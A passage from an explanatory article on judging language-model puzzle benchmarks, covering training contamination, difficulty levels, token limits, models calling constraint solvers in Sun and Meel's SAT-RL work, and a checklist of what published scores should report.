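Evidence for wider benefits is weaker. Chen and colleagues report that puzzle training did not improve general reasoning in the 32-billion-parameter model. The much larger Seed1.5-Thinking gained 0.8 points on AIME 2024, 1.9 on AIME 2025, 0.4 on BeyondAIME and 0.8 on GPQA Diamond, but these gains are small enough to be due to chance.

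Maths scores are open to the same doubt as puzzle scores, because developers also train heavily on maths and then report AIME results, which may not predict ability in other subjects. But many people want a model that can do maths, so an AIME score is useful to them even if it predicts nothing else. Few people need a model that can solve Minesweeper, so the usefulness of a Minesweeper score depends much more on what it predicts about other tasks.

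### Raising the difficulty

Evaluators usually use harder puzzles to address the objection that a model has merely trained for the test, but it can be difficult to establish that these puzzles are harder than any in the training data. MiniMax raised the difficulty in the later stages of training *MiniMax-M1*, so an evaluator who tested that model on harder SynLogic puzzles might be using levels it had already been trained on.

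A library's own "hard" level may also be too easy to serve this purpose. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel report that Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, scored 72.0% on easy, 72.3% on medium and 73.2% on hard puzzles in a set of 1,901 from Enigmata. The mix of tasks differs somewhat between levels, which may hide a small decline. Still, if a model fails as often on easy puzzles as on hard ones, difficulty probably isn't the main reason for its failures. Faulty verifiers and misunderstood answer formats are worth checking for before anyone makes the puzzles harder.

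A model that does well on puzzles far beyond its training range may have learned a procedure that works at any size. For example, it can list the entries of a matrix in spiral order by reading off the outer ring, removing it, and repeating. A model that learned this on 10×10 matrices could apply it to 50×50 ones. But the procedure is no help in Countdown or Sudoku, so the result would be almost no evidence of ability on other tasks. Raising the difficulty within one task therefore doesn't test whether a skill extends to other tasks, which is what the dispute is about.

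Failure on harder puzzles can be just as hard to interpret, because a model with a correct method may run out of tokens. A model could solve knights-and-knaves puzzles by checking every combination of truth-tellers and liars. If it writes 20 tokens for each combination, a full check takes 1,280 tokens for six characters (64 combinations) and 20,480 for ten (1,024 combinations). Under the 16,384-token limit that Liu and colleagues used when training their smaller SynLogic model, this method would often run out of tokens with ten characters.

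A model that learned to check every combination might also do better on many other small puzzles where that method is useful. An evaluator would need to test this on an unfamiliar puzzle with few combinations, because adding characters to the same puzzle would only make the check longer.

### When the model can call a solver

Access to tools changes what a puzzle score measures, even when the training history is clear. A constraint solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions. Given the rules and clues of a Sudoku in a suitable form, it can fill in the grid without a language model.

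Sun and Meel trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to use such solvers. They first fine-tuned it on 1,260 examples of puzzles with working solver programs. Then they used reinforcement learning on SAT-Bench, a collection of logic puzzles that ask whether a set of conditions can all be true. The model writes a program, a separate system runs it and returns the output, and the model can revise the program or give its answer. The training rewards correct answers and also rewards translating the puzzle into conditions that are logically equivalent to the correct ones.

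One of their examples is a 7×7 star-battle puzzle, in which the player must place one star in every row and column with no two stars touching. The model's first program required at least one star in each row but also banned stars from every cell, so the solver found that no solution existed. Because the prompt had stated that there was one, the model identified its conditions as wrong and rewrote them, and the solver then found a valid board. The model showed useful skills in interpreting the rules, turning them into code and finding its own mistake, but the solver did the searching, which would have been most of the work for a model without tools.

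On the 1,901 Enigmata puzzles, the trained model scored 59.9%, compared with 33.9% for the original, but its own reasoning may have improved by less than 26 points. Sun and Meel trained a model to use tools on SAT-Bench without encouraging it to use solvers, and it scored 47.9%, so general practice with tools and answer formats may account for more than half of the gain. The original model's score may also be too low, because the scoring program could read an answer in fewer than 20% of its responses on SAT-Bench.

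Sun and Meel call Enigmata "out-of-domain", but their fine-tuning data includes Sudoku and magic squares, which are also in Enigmata. The two Sudoku tasks and the magic-square task make up 180 of the 1,901 puzzles. Even if the model went from solving none of these to solving all of them, that would explain only 9.5 points of the 26-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from other tasks, such as the code-breaking puzzles, where the score rose from 15% to 100%.

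Their experiments also show that a model can do worse on other puzzles with almost no change in its score on the kind it practised. In SAT-RL, the training prompt assigns the model one of five solvers at random. When Sun and Meel let the model choose instead, it chose the same solver over 99% of the time. Its SAT-Bench score barely changed (97.0% instead of 97.2%), but its Enigmata score fell from 59.9% to 52.7%.

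Raising the difficulty is a particularly weak test when the model has a solver. The program for a 16×16 Sudoku is almost the same as the one for a 9×9, and the solver does the extra searching. The results by level partly fit this. From easy to medium puzzles, the original model's score fell by 13.8 points and the solver-trained model's by 1.8. But the solver-trained model's score then fell from 64.8% on medium puzzles to 50.1% on hard ones, so a solver doesn't remove every difficulty.

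A model that solves puzzles by writing code needs a way to run it. Chen and colleagues found that when their Enigmata model wrote code that nothing executed, 41.8% of its responses were correct, compared with 63.6% when it wrote no code. They conclude that writing code hurt its performance, but the model may have turned to code on the puzzles it found hardest. An evaluator can't tell from code in a response whether the model could run it.

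Scores obtained with a solver are the right ones for a company that plans to give its model a solver, but they are misleading in a comparison with models that had to work without one. Sun and Meel's evaluation prompt doesn't mention tools, so the commercial models in their tables had no instruction to use a solver. On SAT-Bench, the trained model scored 97.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.0%. This supports the claim that a small model trained to use a solver can do better than a much stronger one without that training. To compare the models themselves, an evaluator should test both with the same solver and instructions, and then again without the solver.

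### What a report has to state

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, models with 4 billion parameters averaged 77.6% on Enigmata, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.5% in those by Sun and Meel. These scores are not directly comparable, because the small models had trained on Enigmata's generators and the test sets differed. Xu and colleagues had corrected the puzzles and removed the crosswords, which Sun and Meel's test set still contains.

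To prevent such mistakes, anyone who publishes a score should state:

- the version of the library, any corrections to it, and the tasks, settings, seeds and number of puzzles;
- what is known about each model's training on the same generators or on similar puzzles, including the hardest level it practised and what any teacher model had trained on;
- the same model's score before puzzle training, if it had any;
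- the number of answers per puzzle, the temperature, the token limit and the share of responses that ran out of space;
- the prompt, the required answer format and the share of responses that followed it;
- which tools each model could use, whether the prompt mentioned them, and the score without them;
- the score for each task with its margin of error, and separate averages for tasks the model had practised and tasks it hadn't.
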